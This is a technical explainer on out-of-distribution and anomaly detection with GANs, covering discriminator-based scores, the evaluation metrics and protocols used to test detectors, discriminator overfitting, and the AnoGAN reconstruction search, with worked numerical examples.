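# Out-of-distribution detection with generative adversarial networks

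## What a GAN is and how an out-of-distribution detector is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from a set of examples to produce artificial ones resembling them. Since 2017 researchers have used GANs as OOD detectors, reasoning that a network able to imitate the training data must contain some information about the boundary of their distribution.

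*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of food. If a user uploads a selfie, the classifier can only assign it to a food category, and neural networks often make such assignments with high confidence. A detector should reject the selfie and accept photographs of food. Photographs like those in the training set are the in-distribution data, and the selfie is an OOD input. Developers can't list beforehand everything people will upload, so any collection of non-food pictures they gather for training will omit most of the possibilities.

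Anomaly detection, novelty detection and OOD detection are versions of this problem that differ mainly in what the developer has at training time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes anomaly detection as starting from unfiltered data, which is nearly all "normal" (meaning in-distribution, not Gaussian) but may contain a few anomalies. It describes the training set for novelty detection as clean. Neither task needs class labels. OOD detection usually starts from a labelled set with several classes, because the detector is meant to protect a classifier, whose accuracy it must not reduce. According to *Novel Class Discovery* (2023), OOD methods generally also have some OOD samples available in training.

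Researchers do not keep to these boundaries. Salehi and colleagues observe that the literature uses "anomaly" and "novelty" interchangeably, and many papers on anomaly detection assume perfectly clean training data. Checking what the training set contains is therefore safer than relying on the name of the task.

Someone also has to decide which differences the detector should flag. A familiar dish under odd lighting differs from the training set in appearance (a covariate shift), while a selfie differs in what it shows (a semantic shift). Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that an object recogniser should tolerate a change of camera or image compression and flag only new kinds of object. In factory inspection, however, the detector should catch a small surface defect on an otherwise ordinary product. GAN training does not encode this choice, because the networks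 fit pixels and lighting can matter as much as content.

### The two networks and their objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator $G$, turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial sample $G(z)$, for instance an image. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample came from the training data and not from the generator. A single formula governs both:

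$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real example, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples, $p_z$ is the fixed distribution that supplies $z$ (usually Gaussian or uniform), and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when $D$ gives real examples values near 1. The second is high when $D$ gives artificial samples values near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and adjusts $G$ to lower it, which $G$ can do only through the second term, since it does not appear in the first. The procedure alternates:

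1. Draw a batch of random vectors and a batch of real examples, and run the vectors through $G$.
2. Move the weights of $D$ a small step in the direction that raises $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues took one such step per round.
3. Draw fresh random vectors and move the weights of $G$ a small step in the direction that lowers the second term.
4. Start again.

Early in training, the artificial samples are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The curve of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat there, so $G$ receives hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same end point but gives stronger gradients early on. They also proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the optimum is a generator whose samples follow the data distribution exactly. Real networks have limited capacity, so this proof does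 not apply to them.

The vector $z$ is the latent code of the sample it produces, and the set of all codes is the latent space. A code usually has far fewer numbers than a sample has pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels and so have 784 values. Neighbouring codes tend to give similar images. For example, when Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, the output passed from a 1 to a 5. The generator only turns codes into images. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, which is a network that takes an image and returns its code, and much of the engineering in GAN detectors is meant to compensate for this.

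### Mode collapse and the Wasserstein GAN

GAN training often fails through mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data distribution. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018), a study from Airbus, demonstrates this on 100,000 points in the plane, drawn from seven Gaussian clusters whose centres lie on a circle. The study's standard GAN ended up producing points around only one of the clusters. Once samples from one cluster pass the discriminator, the generator's update favours more of the same, and no term in the objective $V$ directly rewards it for reaching the other clusters. A detector built on this generator would treat normal points from the six missing clusters as anomalies.

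*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the original GAN objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance. With the best possible discriminator, the original objective amounts to minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The paper illustrates the weakness of this divergence with two parallel vertical lines, one holding the real data and the other, at a distance $\theta$, holding the artificial data. The divergence is $\log 2$ at every nonzero distance, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The Wasserstein distance, also called the Earth-Mover distance, is the least work needed to move the mass of one distribution onto the other, where work is mass times distance moved. For the two lines it equals $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as they get closer.

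Nobody can compute that distance directly for images, but it has an equivalent form that a network can approximate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f(G(z))]$$

In this formula, $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's samples and $f$ is the critic, the network that replaces the discriminator. The critic outputs any real number rather than a probability. The condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ (the Lipschitz constraint) means that the critic's outputs for two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Without this constraint, multiplying $f$ by ever larger numbers could widen the gap between the averages without limit. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap, five steps at a time in the original experiments, and then adjusts the generator to narrow it.

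Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the constraint, up to a constant factor, by clipping every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, though they called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that grows as the critic's slope, measured at points between real and artificial samples, moves further from 1.

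Arjovsky and colleagues claim that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. Haloui and colleagues' experiment fits the claim, though only in two dimensions. With the slope penalty, their generator covered all seven clusters, but it also scattered some points in the gaps between them. For a detector, this is the opposite fault to mode collapse, because a generator that can produce points where no normal data lie may also be able to copy an anomaly.

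### From samples to an anomaly score

A detector needs a number for each input. A probability density would work, since the detector could flag inputs with low density, but a GAN produces samples without providing a density. Goodfellow and colleagues list the lack of an explicit $p_g(x)$ among the main disadvantages of their method. To compare their model with others, they had to estimate the density by drawing many samples, placing a small Gaussian on each and adding the Gaussians together, and they say this estimate works badly in high dimensions. A GAN-based detector therefore needs a rule for computing an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs less like the training data. This score can come from three sources.

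The discriminator already outputs a number for any input, and the simplest detector uses that number as its score. Its weakness is that the discriminator was trained only on real data and the generator's imitations, and those imitations may not resemble the anomalies the detector later receives.

A reconstruction-based detector uses the generator instead. It looks for the closest copy of the input that the generator can produce, and its score is the difference between the two, called the reconstruction error. AnoGAN, the first GAN built for anomaly detection, worked this way. Salehi and colleagues point out that this method assumes every normal input has a latent code that reproduces it closely and no anomaly does. The first assumption fails under mode collapse, and the second fails if the generator is versatile enough to reproduce anomalies.

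A detector can also measure distance in an embedding. A network maps each input to a short vector, training pulls the vectors of normal data into a compact region, and the score is the distance from that region. The GAN either helps shape the embedding or supplies artificial samples that the network learns to map outside the region.

### Three measures on one set of scores

Suppose a test set holds 20 normal inputs and 4 anomalies, with the following invented scores. The anomalies receive 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.40. Four of the normal inputs receive 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35, and the other sixteen all fall below 0.30. Going down the list from the top gives this:

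| Score | Input | Anomalies so far | Inputs so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | anomaly | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | anomaly | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | normal | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | normal | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | anomaly | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | normal | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | anomaly | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 0.35 | normal | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. Pairing each of the 4 anomalies with each of the 20 normal inputs gives 80 pairs. The anomalies at 0.90 and 0.85 score higher than all 20 normal inputs, the one at 0.50 scores higher than 18, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than 17. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 75 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 75/80, or about 0.94. Random scores would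 give 0.5.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. Ahmed and Courville compute the area as an average of the precision at each point where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. Each of the four anomalies adds a quarter to recall, so the AUPRC is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.57) / 4, or 0.79. The chance level is the share of anomalies in the test set, here 4 in 24, or 0.17.

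FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the normal inputs. Here, 19 of the 20 normal inputs must pass, so the detector rejects only the one at 0.80. It also accepts two of the four anomalies, those at 0.50 and 0.40, so FPR95 is 0.50. Lower is better. "Positive" here means in-distribution. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines a false positive as an OOD input that the detector mistakes for a normal one.

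The same detector has an AUROC of 0.94 and misses half the anomalies. The measures also differ in how they depend on the rarity of anomalies. If the test set contained ten copies of every normal input, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUPRC would drop from 0.79 to 0.56 because there would be ten times as many false alarms. Ahmed and Courville reject AUROC because it makes detectors look too good when anomalies are rare and finding them is the whole purpose. Their point is sound for deployment, but it also means that an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of the test set. Yang and colleagues add that some papers compute AUPRC with normal inputs as the positive class, which would put the chance level at 0.83 in the small example.

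### Three ways to build the test

Most tests reuse datasets made for classification. In the one-class protocol, one class is normal and all others are anomalies. For example, a researcher trains on the zeros in MNIST and tests on all ten digits, then repeats this with each other digit as the normal class and reports the mean. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this design ubiquitous, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses it, with ten one-class problems each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

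The held-out-class protocol instead treats nine classes together as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. A common test in OOD detection uses separate datasets, for example all of CIFAR-10 as in-distribution inputs and SVHN's images of house numbers as OOD inputs.

How much the choice matters is clear from Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, who ran the same two detectors on CIFAR-10 under both class-based protocols. Neither is a GAN. "Geometric" trains a network to recognise how someone has rotated or shifted an image, and DN2 measures the distance to the nearest training images in the features of a ready-made network. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which also fixes the chance level of AUPRC when anomalies are the positive class:

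| Protocol | Normal | Anomalous | Chance AUPRC | AUROC, Geometric | AUROC, DN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | 1 class | 9 classes | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| Held-out class | 9 classes | 1 class | 0.10 | 0.617 | 0.717 |
| Dataset against dataset | all 10 classes | another dataset | 0.50 if equal in size | not tested | not tested |

Both methods lose more than 0.2 AUROC even though the methods and images stay the same. Bergman and colleagues attribute Geometric's drop to the variety of the normal data. The detector relies on the network failing on unfamiliar images, but a network trained on nine kinds of object also performs well on the tenth. Reconstruction with a GAN raises the same concern, since a generator that can produce nine classes has learned more features that it can combine to reproduce the tenth. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports a similar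 effect under an intermediate protocol, with five CIFAR-10 classes as normal. Two existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on two of the four splits, which is close to guessing.

AUPRC values need even more care, because the score expected by chance equals the share of anomalies in the test set. Haloui and colleagues used the held-out-class protocol on MNIST and obtained 0.97 with the digit 0 as the anomaly and 0.51 with the digit 1. They tested on a fifth of the normal images plus every image of the held-out digit. With roughly 7,000 images per digit, anomalies make up about 36% of such a test set, so 0.51 is a modest gain over chance. The same score would be respectable on an ordinary MNIST test set, where the held-out digit makes up about a tenth of the images. Mean scores can also obscure wide variation between classes. Geometric's mean of 0.860 in the one-class protocol covers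 classes that range from 0.724 to 0.957.

Researchers disagree over which protocol to trust. Ahmed and Courville discourage the one-class design because practical one-class problems usually concern subtle variations of the same object, whereas the benchmark asks a detector to tell aeroplanes from frogs. They object even more strongly to testing one dataset against another. Simple image statistics can separate photographs of objects from house numbers, and a detector may pick up quirks of how each dataset was collected. Tiny ImageNet, a popular source of OOD images for CIFAR-10, also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, just as CIFAR-10 does. They recommend holding out each class in turn, which keeps the source of the images constant. Bergman and colleagues reply that both class-based settings occur in practice. That seems right, since a factory line with a single product is a one-class case,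 but a benchmark whose anomalies are too easy to detect is still a poor test.

Ahmed and Courville built a harder test from six kinds of spider in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, holding out one kind at a time. A detector that flags a classifier's least confident predictions reached an average AUPRC of 0.21, where chance is about 0.17. By contrast, in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report results of around 99% on common one-class image tests with CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned images. They consider those tests saturated, and for OOD detection they point to newer benchmarks that divide ImageNet's classes into known and unknown.

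## Using the discriminator's own score

To use the discriminator as a detector, the developer trains the GAN on normal data, discards the generator and flags new inputs that the discriminator gives a low probability of being real. The anomaly score is $1 - D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is that probability. Scoring is fast because it takes a single pass through one network. The survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still lists this method and notes that it relies on the discriminator's capacity to recognise departures from the normal data. Whether it has that capacity depends on its training objective.

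### The optimal discriminator

Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_g$ again be the density of its samples. The objective $V$ then becomes a single integral over all possible inputs:

$$V = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

If $D$ is free to take any value at each $x$, the integral is largest when the bracket is largest at every point separately. At one point, write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $y$ for $D(x)$. The bracket is $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, and its slope in $y$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$. The slope is zero when $a(1-y) = by$, which gives $y = a/(a+b)$. Since the curve bends downwards everywhere between 0 and 1, this is its maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal discriminator in this way:

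$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

This value depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so an input that is extremely rare under both distributions gets the same value as one that is common under both if the ratio is the same. $D^*$ is 1/2 wherever the two densities are equal. If the generator matches the data distribution exactly, $D^*$ is therefore 1/2 for every normal input, typical or rare.

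Where neither distribution has any mass, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the bracket is zero for every $y$ and the objective does not constrain the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that $D$ does not need to be defined there. However, this region is the important one for a detector. A selfie sent to a food classifier resembles neither the food photographs nor the generator's imitations, so its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

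### An outlier that looks more real than the data

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator is slightly off, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Dividing one density by the other and simplifying gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(0.5x - 0.125)}$$

The table lists this value for five points. The last column lists it for a generator that errs in the other direction, with mean −0.5.

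| $x$ | $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ | $D^*(x)$, generator mean 0.5 | $D^*(x)$, generator mean −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.994 | 0.008 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.294 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| 10 | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.008 | 0.994 |

With the generator's mean at 0.5, the discriminator gives the extreme outlier at −10 a score of 0.994 and the most typical point only 0.531. The generator produces too few points on the left, so the further left an input lies, the more likely it is to have come from the data rather than the generator. The outlier at 10 scores 0.008, so the detector flags it. In a test with equal numbers of anomalies at −10 and 10, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

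A better generator does not fix this. With its mean at 0.01, the outlier at −10 scores 0.525 and the typical point 0.500, so the outlier still wrongly scores higher, and the two scores are now nearly equal. A real network would be less predictable than the formula, because no training set drawn from these distributions would contain a point near −10.

Goodfellow gave the same warning in July 2017, answering an online question about outlier detection. Haloui and colleagues quote him as saying that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". It separates real data only from the generator's output. He thought it would help with anomaly detection only if the developer could make that output resemble the anomalies.

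This weakness comes from the training objective, and a different objective can remove it. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) studies a related kind of GAN, whose discriminator assigns an energy to each input, and adds a term to the objective that depends on the generator's distribution. For one choice of this term, the optimal energy is $-p_{\text{data}}(x)$ plus a constant, which would be a true density score, with the highest energy for the least probable inputs. If the added term is constant, the optimal discriminator cannot rank points within the region where data occur. It is guaranteed only to give points outside that region equal or higher energy than points inside.

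### The critic on clusters and on digits

These results describe an optimum that real training does not reach, so a trained network might still produce a useful score. Haloui and colleagues tested this in 2018 with the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. The formula for $D^*$ does not apply to a critic, but critics have a similar problem. Once the real and generated distributions match, the objective is zero for every permitted critic, whatever it outputs for inputs outside those distributions.

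They began with the seven Gaussian clusters in the plane. After training, they recorded the critic's lowest and highest outputs on the training points and treated any point with an output outside this interval as an anomaly. They judged from a map of the outputs across the plane that the critic might be useful for detection, but reported no detection score.

An interval works better than a single threshold. In the one-dimensional example, it would flag −10 as well as 10, since no training point would get a value as high as 0.994. But it can fail in two dimensions. Suppose the data are centred on (0, 0) and the generator's samples on (0.5, 0), both with variance 1 in each direction. The optimal discriminator then depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so the point (0, 10), which is as extreme an outlier as before, gets 0.531, the same value as the centre of the data.

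With images, this can happen in far more directions. Haloui and colleagues trained a convolutional Wasserstein GAN on the MNIST digits 1 to 9, then ran the critic on the test set, treating 0 as the anomaly. The critic's scores did not separate the zeros from the other digits. They suspected that the cause was the number of dimensions, 784 instead of 2, and added that using the critic alone had no clear theoretical basis.

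This result comes from one held-out digit and was judged from a plot. But the same researchers reached an AUPRC of 0.97 on the zeros with a reconstruction-based score, so the digit was not inherently hard to detect. They concluded that the discriminator is weak at finding anomalies and turned to the generator.

### Rejecting normal images outside the training set

A detector can also make the opposite error and reject new inputs that come from the training distribution. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced BigGAN. They noticed that the discriminator's loss approached zero during training, and suspected that the discriminator was memorising the training images. To check, they ran discriminators on ImageNet's training images and validation images, the latter not used in training. The discriminators classed more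 than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images. Changing the regularisation, which is meant to limit overfitting, made no difference.

Brock and colleagues took this as confirmation that the discriminator was memorising its training data. They did not consider this a defect, because the discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful training signal, not to generalise.

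A detector does have to generalise. Every validation image is in-distribution, so a detector that flagged whatever these discriminators classed as generated would reject 45–50% of legitimate inputs. The discriminators reject these images, which come from the region where real data are plentiful, because they have fitted their training sample too closely. The outlier at −10 passes for a different reason. Neither the data nor the generator's samples constrain the score that far out, and more training data would not change that. The two faults can also occur separately. A discriminator that accepted only exact copies of its training images would catch every anomaly but also reject every new legitimate image.

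The BigGAN check used no OOD images and only one threshold, so it does not measure how well the raw outputs rank normal inputs above anomalies. A lower threshold might have accepted most of the validation images.

Readers have disagreed about what the 50–55% means. In the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, the original poster asked why the figure was not close to 0%. A discriminator that had simply memorised its training set should reject nearly all validation images, because it has not memorised them and, unlike the generator's samples, they are not optimised to fool it. Since all the validation images are real, a discriminator that always answered "generated" would have scored 0%, so one commenter was too quick to dismiss 50% as what coin-flipping gives in a two-way choice. The original poster came to think that the network behaves nonsensically on anything other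 than training images and generated ones, which puts it near chance.

Another participant suggested that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image and pushes the generator out of it, and that these regions shrink as training continues. If so, some new images would pass because they fall inside a region. The same participant found pure memorisation hard to reconcile with BigGAN's stable training on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection that the training runs probably went through at most four or five times. Nobody in the discussion ran an experiment to decide between these explanations.

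### Why finite training sets cause this

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation. Samples from a continuous distribution practically never coincide, so the real training examples and the generated samples share no members, even if the generator matches the data distribution perfectly. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore give 1 to every real example and 0 to every generated one. Training on these samples moves the discriminator towards that solution and away from $D^*$, which for such a generator would be 1/2 everywhere. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) had already described a theoretical case in which the optimal discriminator is 1 on all the data and 0 on all generated samples.

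Thanh-Tung and colleagues illustrated this effect by training a small network for 10,000 steps to separate samples from two Gaussian distributions. Its outputs across the plane looked very different from those of $D^*$. The network still overfitted when given a larger sample that was big enough to characterise both distributions.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, followed the process as it happened. They trained a version of the image generator StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs and recorded the discriminator's raw outputs. At first, the outputs for real and generated faces overlapped. As training continued they drifted apart, and the outputs for held-out validation faces moved towards those for generated faces. The less training data there was, the earlier the quality of the generated images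 began to deteriorate. Karras and colleagues express the degree of overfitting as a ratio. With $\bar{t}$, $\bar{v}$ and $\bar{g}$ for the discriminator's average outputs on training, validation and generated images, it is

$$r_v = \frac{\bar{t} - \bar{v}}{\bar{t} - \bar{g}}$$

When $r_v$ is 0, the discriminator treats validation images like training images, and when it is 1, it treats them like generated images. If the averages were 2 for training images, −2 for generated images and −1 for validation images, $r_v$ would be 3/4. One simple reading of the BigGAN figure is that the validation images were about halfway through this gradual shift when Brock and colleagues measured them. Their accuracies cannot confirm this because they do not show how the outputs were distributed.

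The problem probably affects many anomaly-detection benchmarks too. Karras and colleagues count even CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, as a limited-data case, and the one-class protocol leaves only 5,000 of those images for training.

Both groups propose a remedy. Thanh-Tung and colleagues penalise the discriminator's slope along paths between generated and real samples, which moves the discriminator towards $D^*$. Karras and colleagues apply random transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, to every image the discriminator receives, and use them more often when it overfits more. This prevented overfitting in their experiments, whatever the size of the training set. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey with its own benchmarks, still lists this method among the main techniques for small training sets.

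These remedies should reduce the number of normal inputs that a detector wrongly rejects, but they do not help it find anomalies. Once the generator is good, a discriminator closer to $D^*$ also gives scores closer to 1/2 wherever the real or generated distribution has mass, and its scores elsewhere remain arbitrary. The random transformations may even do harm, because the discriminator learns to class rotated and recoloured images as real. It could then miss a fault such as a rotated part on a production line.

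### Results on defects and corrupted images

The discriminator's score does better when the anomalies are crude. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) compared a GAN's discriminator with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers. The data were synthetic grey images of 40 by 40 pixels, half showing a bright event against a noisy background and half showing only noise. The Bayesian network estimated how strong the event was. Ancell and colleagues repeated the estimate for each image with freshly drawn weights, and flagged the image if the standard deviation of the estimates was above the 95th percentile for in-distribution validation images. The GAN had a comparable architecture and was trained on the same 10,000 images. All results were averages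 over five training runs.

One test turned a growing share of the pixels black or white at random. The discriminator and the Bayesian network flagged similar proportions of the images, except when about 5% to 30% of the pixels were corrupted. The other test blended the images with ImageNet photographs in steps of 10%, and the discriminator flagged more of them. The paper describes the Bayesian network's detection rate on the graph as levelling off at 0.6 to 0.7, but its next sentence gives 60–70% as the share the network missed. It describes the overall result as "similar sensitivity" in the introduction but as a slight lag for the Bayesian network in the conclusion.

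The discriminator was therefore at least competitive in this setting, although the critic failed on MNIST. A likely reason for the difference is the kind of anomaly. Scattered black and white pixels or the textures of a photograph differ from the synthetic images in almost every small patch, while a handwritten 0 consists of the same kind of strokes as the digits 1 to 9 in a new arrangement. Ancell and colleagues also note that the Bayesian network has the practical advantage of using the same weights for its main task and OOD detection, whereas the discriminator is an additional network that can only detect OOD inputs.

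Factory defects are harder. Murase and Fukumizu (2022), in *ALGAN*, worked with MVTec-AD, a set of photographs covering 15 kinds of material and product, with and without defects. They argue that an ordinary discriminator is poorly suited to anomaly detection because successful GAN training leaves it with two nearly identical classes to separate. Their method therefore gives the discriminator additional samples to reject. Some are images that the generator made earlier in training, and others come from latent codes with a standard deviation of 4 in place of the usual 1. The generator's own training does not change. Removing these additions shows what the ordinary discriminator achieves:

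| Extra samples for the discriminator | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.097 |
| Earlier generated images | 0.761 | 0.102 |
| Images from unusual latent codes | 0.779 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.878 | 0.049 |

An AUROC of 0.643 is better than chance but too low for inspection work, and it may overstate the method's performance. Murase and Fukumizu evaluated each network every eight epochs (passes through the training data) on a validation set that included defective products, and kept the version with the best AUROC. A developer with no examples of defects could not do this. The improvement to 0.878 supports Goodfellow's remark, since the discriminator became useful once it could learn from samples closer to anomalies. Fence GAN has the same aim and changes the generator to produce samples at the edge of the data, while other methods train the discriminator with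 real outliers.

The speed advantage is real. ALGAN needed 10.6 milliseconds per image, while the fastest of the three reconstruction-based GANs in the comparison needed 109.8.

The two networks are also hard to balance. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) tested several detectors for a wearable robotic device, including one that used the discriminator's output directly. The GAN was the hardest to tune because the discriminator tended to overpower the generator. The researchers weakened the discriminator with fewer updates, a lower learning rate and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. Even so, the GAN was so sensitive to these settings that it performed worse than detectors that combined several networks.

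### Several discriminators, or a second score

Combining networks can also help GANs detect out-of-distribution inputs. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) found that single discriminators, trained to convergence on a two-dimensional problem, learned boundaries that did not capture the data distribution. It proposed training several GANs separately and measuring how much their discriminators disagree about an input. The score is the variance of the discriminators' logits, which are their raw outputs before conversion to probabilities.

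The earlier table shows why disagreement between discriminators is informative. The discriminators in the last two columns both give the typical point 0 a logit of about 0.1, but they give −10 logits of 5.1 and −4.9. They extrapolate differently because their generators have different errors, but they give similar logits where normal inputs occur because they share training data. This works only if the generators' errors differ. If both generators had a mean of 0.5, both discriminators would classify −10 as real.

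*WAIC, but Why?* reports that the ensemble detected OOD inputs far more effectively than a single GAN, but not better than an ensemble of models that provide a probability density. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) also uses an ensemble of discriminators, to monitor a production process, on the reasoning that an anomaly will fall outside the boundary of some discriminators even if others accept it.

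Other recent detectors keep a single discriminator but do not rely on it alone. *SAGEGAN* (2026), which learns from benign software in order to detect malware, adds an encoder $E$ to the GAN, so that $G(E(x))$ is a copy of the input. The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with the discriminator's logit $\ell(x)$:

$$s(x) = \alpha\,\|x - G(E(x))\|_1 - \beta\,\ell(x)$$

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the input and its copy, and both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 1. The second term raises the score of inputs that the discriminator classifies as fake, but it can also lower the score of an anomaly. In the Gaussian example, subtracting the logit would lower the score of the outlier at −10 by 5.1 and that of the typical point by 0.1. The detector would rank the outlier as more anomalous only if its reconstruction error exceeded the typical point's by more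 than 5.

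## AnoGAN: searching the generator for the closest normal image

AnoGAN scores an input by how much it differs from the closest image its generator can produce. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to find signs of disease in retinal scans. Software trained on labelled scans needs doctors to mark the lesions, and finds only the kinds they marked. Schlegl and colleagues wanted a detector that learns from healthy eyes alone, so that it could also find signs of disease nobody had described yet.

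### The search and the score

The developer first trains an ordinary GAN on healthy images and then freezes the weights of both networks. Because the generator can't work backwards from an image to a code, AnoGAN runs a search for every new image $x$:

1. Draw a random code $z$ from the distribution used in training.
2. Run the code through the generator and compute a loss that measures how much $G(z)$ differs from $x$.
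3. Work out how the loss would change with each number in the code, and move the code a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times in the original experiments. The loss at the last step is the anomaly score.

The search uses the same gradient descent that trains a network, but it changes the code and keeps the weights fixed. It works because nearby codes give similar images, so small steps change the image gradually.

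The loss has two parts. The residual loss compares the images pixel by pixel, and the feature loss compares them inside the discriminator:

$$L_R(z) = \sum_i |x_i - G(z)_i| \qquad\qquad L_F(z) = \sum_j |f_j(x) - f_j(G(z))|$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $f_j(x)$ is the $j$-th output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator when it receives $x$. The search minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the value at the final code is the score:

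$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\,L_R + \lambda\,L_F, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Schlegl and colleagues adapted this loss from a method for filling in missing parts of photographs. That method used the discriminator's final output to check whether the generated image looked real. AnoGAN instead compares the features that $x$ and $G(z)$ produce, so it does not depend on the discriminator's final output, which is unreliable for unfamiliar images.

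In this invented example, each patch has four pixels, healthy tissue has a bright band in the middle, and the discriminator has two features. The table shows where the search ends for a healthy patch and for one in which dark fluid has replaced the band.

| | Healthy patch | Patch with fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Closest image found | (0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) |
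| Residual loss | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Features of $x$ | (1.0, 2.0) | (3.0, 0.5) |
| Features of the image found | (1.2, 1.7) | (1.0, 1.5) |
| Feature loss | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Score | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.20 |

The generator never learned to generate a patch without the band, so the search returns a patch with a faint band. The pixel differences, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), also show where the anomaly is. A doctor needs that location, and a single number from the discriminator can't provide it.

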